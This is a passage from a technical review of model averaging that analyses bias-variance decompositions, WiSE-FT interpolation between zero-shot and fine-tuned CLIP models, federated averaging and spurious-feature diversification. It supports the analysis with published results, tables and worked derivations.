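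The theorem's first term adds up the clients' biases before squaring them, so biases of opposite sign partly cancel. If two equally weighted clients have biases of 0.6 and −0.2 on some input, their average has a bias of 0.2 and a squared bias of 0.04, while the clients' own squared biases are 0.36 and 0.04. Proposition 1 can't represent this cancellation because every bk is the same there.

The two-model formula is the special case with two clients, shares of 1−α and α, and zero for both the first client's variance and the covariance. This leaves ((1−α)·b0 + α·b1)² + α²V, which becomes the formula above when we expand the square and average over inputs. Zhou and colleagues evaluate the error on the clients' combined data, but the derivation also holds for inputs from a different distribution. Under a support mismatch, an input could be new to both models, and both biases would then be heterogeneous.

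Their experiments show how strong the cancellation can be. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, each with images from about two of the ten classes. After local training, the clients' models had test error of around 80%, about what one would expect if a network could recognize only two classes. In a similar set-up with a small convolutional network, the averaged model reached about 62% accuracy in the last rounds of training.

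To find out which factors matter most, Zhou and colleagues tracked them over 400 rounds with ten clients. The training bias stayed close to zero throughout. For about the first 40 rounds, the heterogeneous bias and the distance between the models grew while the averaged model's test error fell. After that, the heterogeneous bias rose and fell with the test error. They conclude that heterogeneous bias and locality dominate after early training, and that covariance is too small to matter.

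The conclusion about bias is plausible, but two quantities that change together during training may both depend on a third, such as the learning rate. The conclusion about covariance is weaker because it relies on a kernel-alignment measure of how similar the clients' outputs were, related to CKAC, which also responds to differences in bias. If the clients' models are independent draws given the network the server sent out, their covariance is zero by definition, just as it is for a fine-tuned model and a fixed zero-shot model.

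Zhou and colleagues wrongly state that variance and covariance are equal when clients are identically distributed, which would make averaging more of their models useless. As in Lemma 3, equality holds only if the models always give the same outputs. The theorem doesn't depend on this claim.

They also propose averaging the server's last few networks, reasoning that different rounds involve different clients and so cover more of the data. Averaging over windows of five rounds raised accuracy from 62.3% to 67.4% in the small-network set-up. They attribute this gain to lower heterogeneous bias, but averaging successive networks would also reduce variance, and we can't separate the two effects using accuracy alone.

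### From squared error to accuracy

The two-model formula describes squared error, and drawing conclusions about accuracy from squared error is riskier with two models than with many. An average of many models can be right because most of them are right, but two models that disagree have no majority. If each model voted for a class, the model with the larger share of the average would always win, so the combination would never be more accurate than the better model.

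Any gain in accuracy must therefore come from the strength of the predictions. Take two classes, and let m0 and m1 be each model's margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. A model is right if its margin is positive. If fine-tuning changed only the last layer, the weight average has the margin

(1−α)·m0 + α·m1.

Where the models disagree, the average is right only if the correct model has the larger margin after weighting. With equal shares, the average is right for margins of 3 and −1 but wrong for margins of 1 and −3. With more than two classes, the average can also be right where both models are wrong, as in the example where two networks ranked the correct class second.

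According to Wortsman and colleagues, each model needs to be more confident where it is the better one. A low C doesn't guarantee this. Two models can have a low C because they make their mistakes on entirely different inputs, yet both can be most confident when they are wrong. Their average would then have a lower squared error than either model but would be no more accurate than the better one.

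### What the terms predict

The formula yields predictions that an experimenter can check, some of which distinguish between the possible sources of a gain.

1. Bias can fall. If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, the locality term is exactly zero. Wortsman and colleagues note that two last layers fine-tuned on the same data end up almost identical, so V is close to zero as well. An average of this kind that has a lower squared error than both models must owe nearly all of its advantage to cancelling biases. Such gains are possible under correlation shift as well as diversity shift.

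2. The part of the gain that comes from variance disappears if we first average several fine-tuning runs and then add the zero-shot model. Averaging M independent runs reduces V to V/M. With C = 0.16 and V = 0.08, the best α would rise from 0.54 towards 0.78 as M grows, and some gain would remain. With C = 0.22, the zero-shot model would stop helping at four runs, when the fine-tuned error reaches 0.22.

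3. Three measurements determine the whole error curve of the ensemble. These are E0, E1 and the mean squared difference D between the models' predictions, and measuring D requires no labels. Since C = (E0 + E1 − D)/2, it takes no additional experiment to find the best α.

4. The best α is above 0.5 exactly when the fine-tuned model has the lower error. The same two networks should therefore need different mixing weights on different test sets, with a higher α on data that resemble the fine-tuning data. Using 0.5 everywhere costs D·(0.5 − α*)², which is little when the two models are about equally good or make similar predictions.

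5. For end-to-end fine-tuning, any difference between the weight average and the output ensemble should vanish at both ends of the line and be largest near the middle. Fine-tuning that moves the weights twice as far in the same direction should make the difference in outputs about four times as large, as long as the curvature stays roughly constant.

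## What experiments on zero-shot and fine-tuned averages show

Wortsman and colleagues ran their WiSE-FT experiments in 2021, before the DiWA decomposition was published, but they reported enough detail to check several of the predictions above. For each of several pretrained models, they give the accuracy at 21 mixing weights on ImageNet and five shifted test sets. These accuracies allow only indirect checks, because the predictions concern squared error.

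The table shows their results for a large CLIP model, in percent. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 classifier got wrong. The best values of α are in brackets.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Last layer fine-tuned | Best average | Fine-tuned end-to-end | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 85.2 | 85.3 (0.8–0.95) | 86.2 | 87.1 (0.6–0.7) |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.9 (0.7, 0.8) | 76.8 | 79.5 (0.5) |
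| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 89.8 (0.35) | 79.8 | 90.3 (0.2–0.3) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 63.0 (0.4–0.5) | 57.9 | 65.0 (0.35–0.4) |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 70.7 (0.3–0.5) | 63.3 | 72.1 (0.25–0.3) |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 79.7 (0.5) | 65.4 | 81.0 (0.25–0.35) |

The scores of the best averages are slightly inflated because Wortsman and colleagues chose α on the test images. On each test set, the end-to-end average with α fixed at 0.5 scores 0 to 1.1 points lower than with the best α.

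### Gains without variance or locality

The last-layer results are the most direct evidence on whether averaging can reduce bias, because the locality term is zero there and the variance is close to zero. The average still beats both models on all five shifted sets, by 0.8 to 2.1 points. Unless accuracy and squared error change very differently here, the two models' biases must partly cancel.

The gains include those on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R, for which Ye and colleagues estimated much more correlation shift than diversity shift. These estimates are doubtful, but if they are right, a zero-shot model can help under correlation shift in practice as well as in theory.

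On ImageNet, the last-layer average gains only 0.1 points. This also fits the two-model formula, because the fine-tuned model is so much better there that the zero-shot model can help only if their errors are weakly correlated.

With end-to-end fine-tuning, the average gains more over the better of the two models, up to 4.1 points on ImageNet-Sketch. The extra gain could come from variance, from biases that cancel more fully, or from the locality term, and we can't tell which from accuracy.

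### The best mixing weight

The formula predicts that the best α is above 0.5 exactly when the fine-tuned model has the lower error. Wortsman and colleagues' tables allow a broader check of this than the one model above. They cover six models fine-tuned end-to-end: two sizes of CLIP, two sizes of BASIC and one of ALIGN (both similar to CLIP), and an image classifier pretrained on JFT, a large collection of labelled photographs. With six test sets each, that makes 36 cases. The best α is on the predicted side of 0.5 in 34 of them, if we count ties in the model's favour. In one of the others the best α is exactly 0.5, and in the last it is between 0.5 and 0.6 although the zero-shot model is one point better. (This count is not in the paper.)

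The test is easy to pass, because any symmetrical bump on top of the straight line between the two accuracies would give the same rule. But it does show that no single α is best on all data, even for the same two networks.

The amount of fine-tuning data has a similar effect. Wortsman and colleagues trained only the last layer, on between 1 and 50 images per class, and averaged the results over seven datasets. With one image per class, the zero-shot model was better than the fine-tuned one and small values of α worked best. With more data, the fine-tuned model was better and larger values of α worked best.

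When one model is much better than the other, using 0.5 can do harm:

| Model and test data | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Equal average | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASIC-L, mean of five shifted sets | 84.1 | 76.3 | 83.4 | 85.0 |
| CLIP, YTBB-Robust (video frames) | 95.8 | 66.5 | 89.7 | 96.0 |
| ALIGN, ImageNet | 76.4 | 88.2 | 86.3 | 88.3 |
| JFT classifier, ImageNet | 72.9 | 85.4 | 82.9 | 85.4 |
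| CLIP, WILDS-FMoW (satellite images, worst region) | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 49.7 |

In the first four rows, the equal average is worse than the better model, and even the best α adds less than one point. For the JFT classifier, it adds nothing. In the formula, the error cross-product C is then about as large as the fine-tuned model's own error.

The satellite images are more surprising. The zero-shot model is wrong on about three quarters of them, but including it still raises accuracy by 3.5 points. If we let error rates stand in for squared errors, the explanation is simple. The fine-tuned model is also wrong on more than half of these images, so averaging helps as long as the correlation between the errors is below √(54.0/76.2) = 0.84. For the video frames in the second row, the correlation would have to be below √(4.2/33.5) = 0.35. What matters is the ratio of the two errors, and a poor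 zero-shot model can be useful if the fine-tuned model is also poor. (The paper doesn't make this calculation.)

### The shape of the curve

The formula also says that the ensemble's squared error is a parabola in α, fixed by the errors of the two models and the difference D between their predictions. Wortsman and colleagues don't report D, but we can still ask whether accuracy follows a curve of the form

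(1−α)·A0 + α·A1 + k·α(1−α),

where A0 and A1 are the accuracies of the two models. The value at α = 0.5 determines k, and the other 18 values between the endpoints then test the fit. The table gives the largest miss in percentage points. (The fit is an addition to the published results.)

| Model and test data | Last layer | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| Large CLIP, ImageNet | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Large CLIP, mean of shifted sets | 0.2 | 0.6 |
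| Smaller CLIP, ImageNet | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Smaller CLIP, mean of shifted sets | 0.3 | 0.7 |

For last-layer fine-tuning, accuracy as a function of α is very close to a parabola, so measuring it on labelled data at three values of α is enough to predict the rest almost exactly. A parabola fits less well for end-to-end fine-tuning, where accuracy rises faster than the parabola near the zero-shot end.

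The locality term, the obvious difference between the two columns, can explain at most part of this misfit. The smaller model's last-layer curve has no locality term and still misses by 0.4 points, so some of the misfit must come from using accuracy in place of squared error. End-to-end fine-tuning also changes the predictions more, which allows both effects to be larger.

There is less evidence about the gap between the weight average and the output ensemble. Wortsman and colleagues compared the two for end-to-end fine-tuning and found that both improve on the usual trade-off between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift. They plot the results but don't analyse how the gap depends on α. They cite earlier evidence that networks become closer to linear in their weights late in training, a phase they compare to fine-tuning. That evidence supports the idea that the gap is small, but it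 doesn't test the prediction that the gap is largest near the middle of α's range.

### Is there variance left to remove?

Fine-tuned models with similar ImageNet accuracy can differ widely in accuracy under distribution shift. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model for ten epochs with learning rates of 3·10⁻⁵ and 3·10⁻⁶. The resulting models differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on the shifted sets. If we count the learning rate as part of the learning procedure, some of this difference is variance, and mixing in the zero-shot model should help by reducing that variance. They did find that WiSE-FT made the choice of learning rate much less important.

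A better test would average several fine-tuning runs before adding the zero-shot model, to see how much of the gain is left. The last-layer experiments partly answer this, because they had almost no variance to begin with and some gain remained. Buades and Lisani's test of Model Stock also gives a partial answer. Combining two fine-tuned models with the pretrained one scored 1.7 points above the pretrained model, which was the best of the three individual models.

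Wortsman and colleagues also tried something close to this test within a single run. An exponential moving average (EMA) keeps a running average μ of the weights by setting

μ_t = β·μ_(t−1) + (1−β)·θ_t

after every training step, where β is slightly below 1. Started from zero and rescaled by 1/(1−β^T) after T steps, it is an average of the fine-tuned weights alone. It raised accuracy both on ImageNet and under shift. Interpolating between this average and the zero-shot weights could then improve accuracy under shift further, so averaging within the run had not used up the whole gain. But weights from one run share many of their deviations, and the EMA may have left much of the variance in place.

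If the EMA instead starts from the pretrained weights, it is already a form of WiSE-FT. Expanding the recursion gives

μ_T = β^T·θ0 + (1−β^T)·(average of the fine-tuned weights),

so α is 1−β^T. For β = 0.9999 and 10,000 steps, α is about 0.63. Someone who uses this common technique during fine-tuning may therefore be mixing in the zero-shot model without intending to.

### The linear model in full

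Hao and colleagues claim that variance is the main reason to average the two models, at least on the fine-tuning task. They make this precise with a linear model in which the correct weights for the pretraining task and the new task share a common part, and each task adds its own random part with equal variance in every direction. For the new task, this variance is ζ. The inputs vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others. The new task's inputs use only some of these directions, which represents the narrower scope of fine-tuning data.

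Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the new task's inputs, and let P be the projection onto the directions that the fine-tuning examples span. If fine-tuning fits its examples exactly, the averaged model's error on the new task is approximately

ζ·tr[(I − αP)²Σ] + α²·N,

where N is the error that fine-tuning picks up from noise in its labels. Hao and colleagues call the first term bias and the second variance.

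Their main theorem compares the models under conditions on the size of the noise, the number of directions and the difference between the tasks. It also covers fine-tuning with a penalty λ on the squared distance from the pretrained weights. With high probability over the training inputs:

- Fine-tuning with a moderate penalty has a lower error on the new task than fine-tuning without one, which in turn has a lower error than the pretrained model.
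- Averaging with the pretrained model lowers the error on the new task further, if α is at least some threshold α′ and λ is below λ′ = σ²/(nζ). Here σ² is the variance of the label noise and n the number of examples.
- Averaging lowers the sum of the errors on the two tasks for α down to α′/2, and for penalties up to 2λ′.

The threshold α′ has a complicated definition in the paper, but without a penalty it is just the best mixing weight from the two-model formula. To see this, write R = ζ·tr(PΣ) for the bias that fine-tuning removes. Since P² = P, the error above becomes

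E0 − (2α − α²)·R + α²·N,

which is lowest at α = R/(R + N). With R = 0.20 and N = 0.05, as in the earlier example, every α between 0.6 and 1 improves on the fine-tuned model. The earlier conclusion that the gain on the new task comes entirely from shrinking the noise also holds when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. The task difference is spread equally over all directions, so C still equals the fine-tuned model's squared bias on average. (This derivation, and those in the next three paragraphs, are additions to the published analysis.)

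The theorem supports Hao and colleagues' preference for averaging rather than a penalty only when the penalty is below λ′, the value one would choose knowing the noise level and the size of the task difference. At λ = λ′, their formula for the threshold gives α′ = 1, so mixing in any of the pretrained model increases the error on the new task. In this theoretical model, averaging therefore helps on the new task only by compensating for a penalty that is too weak.

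In practice we don't know the best penalty, and trying another one means fine-tuning again, while trying another α doesn't. Hao and colleagues deliberately use a very small penalty to imitate this difficulty in the simulation where they compare errors on the new task alone, and the average does best. In Wortsman and colleagues' last-layer experiments, penalising the distance from the zero-shot weights did no better than averaging, although they tried many penalties.

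The theorem says nothing about a third, shifted distribution, but we can extend it to one. Suppose that on the shifted data the correct weights have moved only a fraction s of the way from the pretrained weights to those of the new task. Fine-tuning now overshoots in the directions it has learned, while the pretrained model undershoots. The best α becomes s·R/(R + N), with R and N computed for the shifted inputs. If these still give R = 0.20 and N = 0.05, and the squared task difference is 0.30, the errors are:

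| Fraction s | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Best α | Best average | Many fine-tuned runs averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.8 | 0.140 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.4 | 0.035 | 0.075 |

At s = 1, averaging over many noisy versions of the fine-tuning labels would be better than mixing in the pretrained model. At s = 0.5, mixing in the pretrained model is better, because C is below the squared bias and the two biases partly cancel. So the gain from the zero-shot model can come from reducing variance on the fine-tuning task and mostly from reducing bias under shift. This would explain why the best α in the CLIP experiments was lower on most of the shifted sets than on ImageNet.

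### Language models

Hao and colleagues tested the idea on three open language models of 7 to 9 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on Dolly, a dataset of instructions and responses, and scored it on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 two-part questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The two penalties discourage large weights and distance from the pretrained weights, respectively.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
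|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 5.68 | 6.57 | 6.52 |
| Penalty on size | 5.84 | 6.81 | 6.59 |
| Penalty on size, then averaged with pretrained | 5.96 | 7.10 | 6.83 |
| Penalty on distance | 5.78 | 6.68 | 6.65 |
| Penalty on distance, then averaged with pretrained | 5.85 | 6.84 | 6.89 |

Averaging improves the score in all six comparisons, by 0.07 to 0.29. The improvements for Llama are small compared with the effect of the random seed. Five seeds of the averaged Llama model with the size penalty scored between 5.84 and 6.01, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the lowest of these equals the score in the table without averaging. Hao and colleagues consider this spread acceptably small. The consistent improvement across models is better evidence that averaging helps than any single difference, though the evidence would be stronger with several seeds for the models that were not averaged.

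The spread in total score across seeds doesn't measure the variance in the decomposition either. As with image classifiers, runs can have almost the same total score and still give very different answers to individual questions.

Other results are consistent with the theory's account of overfitting. Llama's MT-Bench score fell quickly when fine-tuning continued for more epochs. Averaging also gave a better balance between MT-Bench and two tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Even with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, averaging raised the MT-Bench score from 5.83 to 5.99 but changed the scores on the two general tests by less than 0.2 points. These results don't show that the improvement comes from lower variance, because lower bias would also raise the scores.

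### When both models are wrong and the average is right

Wortsman and colleagues attribute the gains to the two models being complementary. For last-layer fine-tuning, they counted the inputs that exactly one model gets right and found that the predictions differ considerably both on ImageNet and under shift, even though the models share an encoder. The average also tends to agree with the correct model. When the two models disagree, the average agrees with the zero-shot model more often on every shifted set except ImageNet-V2, and with the fine-tuned model more often on ImageNet.

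Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) found in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that this explanation is incomplete. They sorted the test images by whether the zero-shot model, the fine-tuned model and their weight average classified each one correctly. On all five shifted sets, the weight average correctly classified a substantial share of images that both models got wrong.

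On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the average's gain on images that both models got wrong was larger than its whole improvement over the better model. Among the remaining images, the average must therefore have lost more images that the better model got right than it gained from those that only the weaker model got right. On these two sets, then, choosing between the models' answers slightly lowered accuracy relative to the better model.

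Lin and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with a classifier for dogs, cows and camels. In the training photographs, cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. One model relies on the animal's shape and the background, and a second relies on shape and fur. Given a brown dog on grass, they produce the scores (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0.6), so the first answers "cow" and the second answers "camel". The mean of the scores is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which gives the correct answer, "dog".

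This example is consistent with the decomposition. It has the same form as the earlier example of two wrong classifiers with a correct mean, and the two-model formula covers both if we sum the errors over classes. Each model's squared error on the dog is 0.72 and C is 0.36, so the formula gives 0.54 for the equal average, which matches its actual error. The assumption that all members have the same bias fails here, but only because a zero-shot model and the model fine-tuned from it are trained differently.

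### Many misleading cues

Lin and colleagues go further and argue that averaging reduces failures due to bias in general. Their theoretical model has three classes and unlimited training data. Some features always indicate the right class. The others, called spurious, do so only in training. In a new environment, each spurious feature is reassigned at random with probability p, so it points to each of the two wrong classes with probability p/3.

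Suppose each of two models learns two reliable features and three spurious ones, with none in common. A single model fails on a class if all three of its spurious features point to the same wrong class, outvoting the two reliable ones. It also fails half the time when the scores are tied. The ensemble has four reliable features and six spurious ones, and it needs at least five spurious features to point the same wrong way, or four of them for a tie. Its error is 2p⁵/81 + 17p⁶/729. At p = 0.9 this is 2.7%, compared with 13.5% for a single model. (Lin and colleagues print p³/9 for the single model, which would be 8.1%, but counting ties as their ensemble formula does gives 5p³/27.)

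The size of the gain depends on whether the weaker model has learned any reliable features. In one example, a model with five reliable features does worse when combined with a model that has none.

Whether this improvement counts as reducing bias depends on what is treated as random. Lin and colleagues use "variance" for the effect of fitting label noise, which disappears with unlimited data, so they attribute all remaining errors to bias. Ramé and colleagues' definition of variance includes the disagreement between two runs that learn different spurious features by chance, so Proposition 1 covers the improvement as stated. A zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version learn different features for a systematic reason, so in that case the improvement does come from reduced bias.

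Their experiment with MultiColorMNIST belongs to the first kind. They added 32 coloured patches to images of digits, each of which matches the digit perfectly in training but not at test. They then trained two networks that differed only in their initial weights:

| Probability p that a patch loses its link | Model 1 | Model 2 | Output ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 78.6 |
| 0.80 | 48.6 | 49.3 | 55.3 |
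| 0.90 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 29.3 |

The ensemble gained little with a single colour cue, as Ramé and colleagues had found on Colored MNIST. With 32 cues, each network relied on a different subset and made different mistakes. So the failure on Colored MNIST came partly from every run having only one misleading cue to learn. A changed link between cue and label can cause variance as well as bias, and ordinary averaging can reduce the variance.

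The same theory predicts when a weight average beats an output ensemble. A feature that both models have learned counts twice as much as an unshared one in the ensemble, but four times as much in the weight average. This extra emphasis helps if the shared features are mostly reliable. *WARM* later used the same mechanism to explain why weight averages memorise less.

### Overconfidence

An average can go wrong if one model's scores are much larger than the other's. Lin and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP is well calibrated (its confidence roughly matches its accuracy), while the fine-tuned model is far too confident under shift. On ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned model's average confidence was over 70%, but it was right on only 37% of images. Wortsman and colleagues had reported that the zero-shot model is more confident on shifted data. The two findings are compatible because Wortsman and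 colleagues measured the gap between the two highest raw scores of models with a fine-tuned last layer, whereas Lin and colleagues measured probabilities, apparently for models fine-tuned end to end.

The proposed remedy, BANG, discourages overconfidence during fine-tuning, before the weights are averaged. It uses Mixup, which trains on blended images, and label smoothing, which replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with a lower value. For the smaller CLIP model, this raised the averaged model's mean accuracy on the five shifted sets from 63.0% to 64.9%. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed (81.7% and 81.6%).

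The fine-tuned model on its own also improved under shift, from 53.8% to 56.6%, so better calibration might not be the cause of BANG's gain. To isolate the effect of calibration, Lin and colleagues divided the ordinary fine-tuned model's weights by various constants before averaging, which reduces its confidence without retraining. This nearly matched BANG.

In an output ensemble, halving the fine-tuned model's scores has the same effect on the answer as reducing its share with a smaller α. But in a weight average, when fine-tuning has changed the whole network, rescaling its weights and reducing its share are different operations, and the two-model formula can't determine which is better because it uses only the outputs. In Wortsman and colleagues' results for this CLIP model, the best α raised mean accuracy under shift only from 63.0% to 63.5%.
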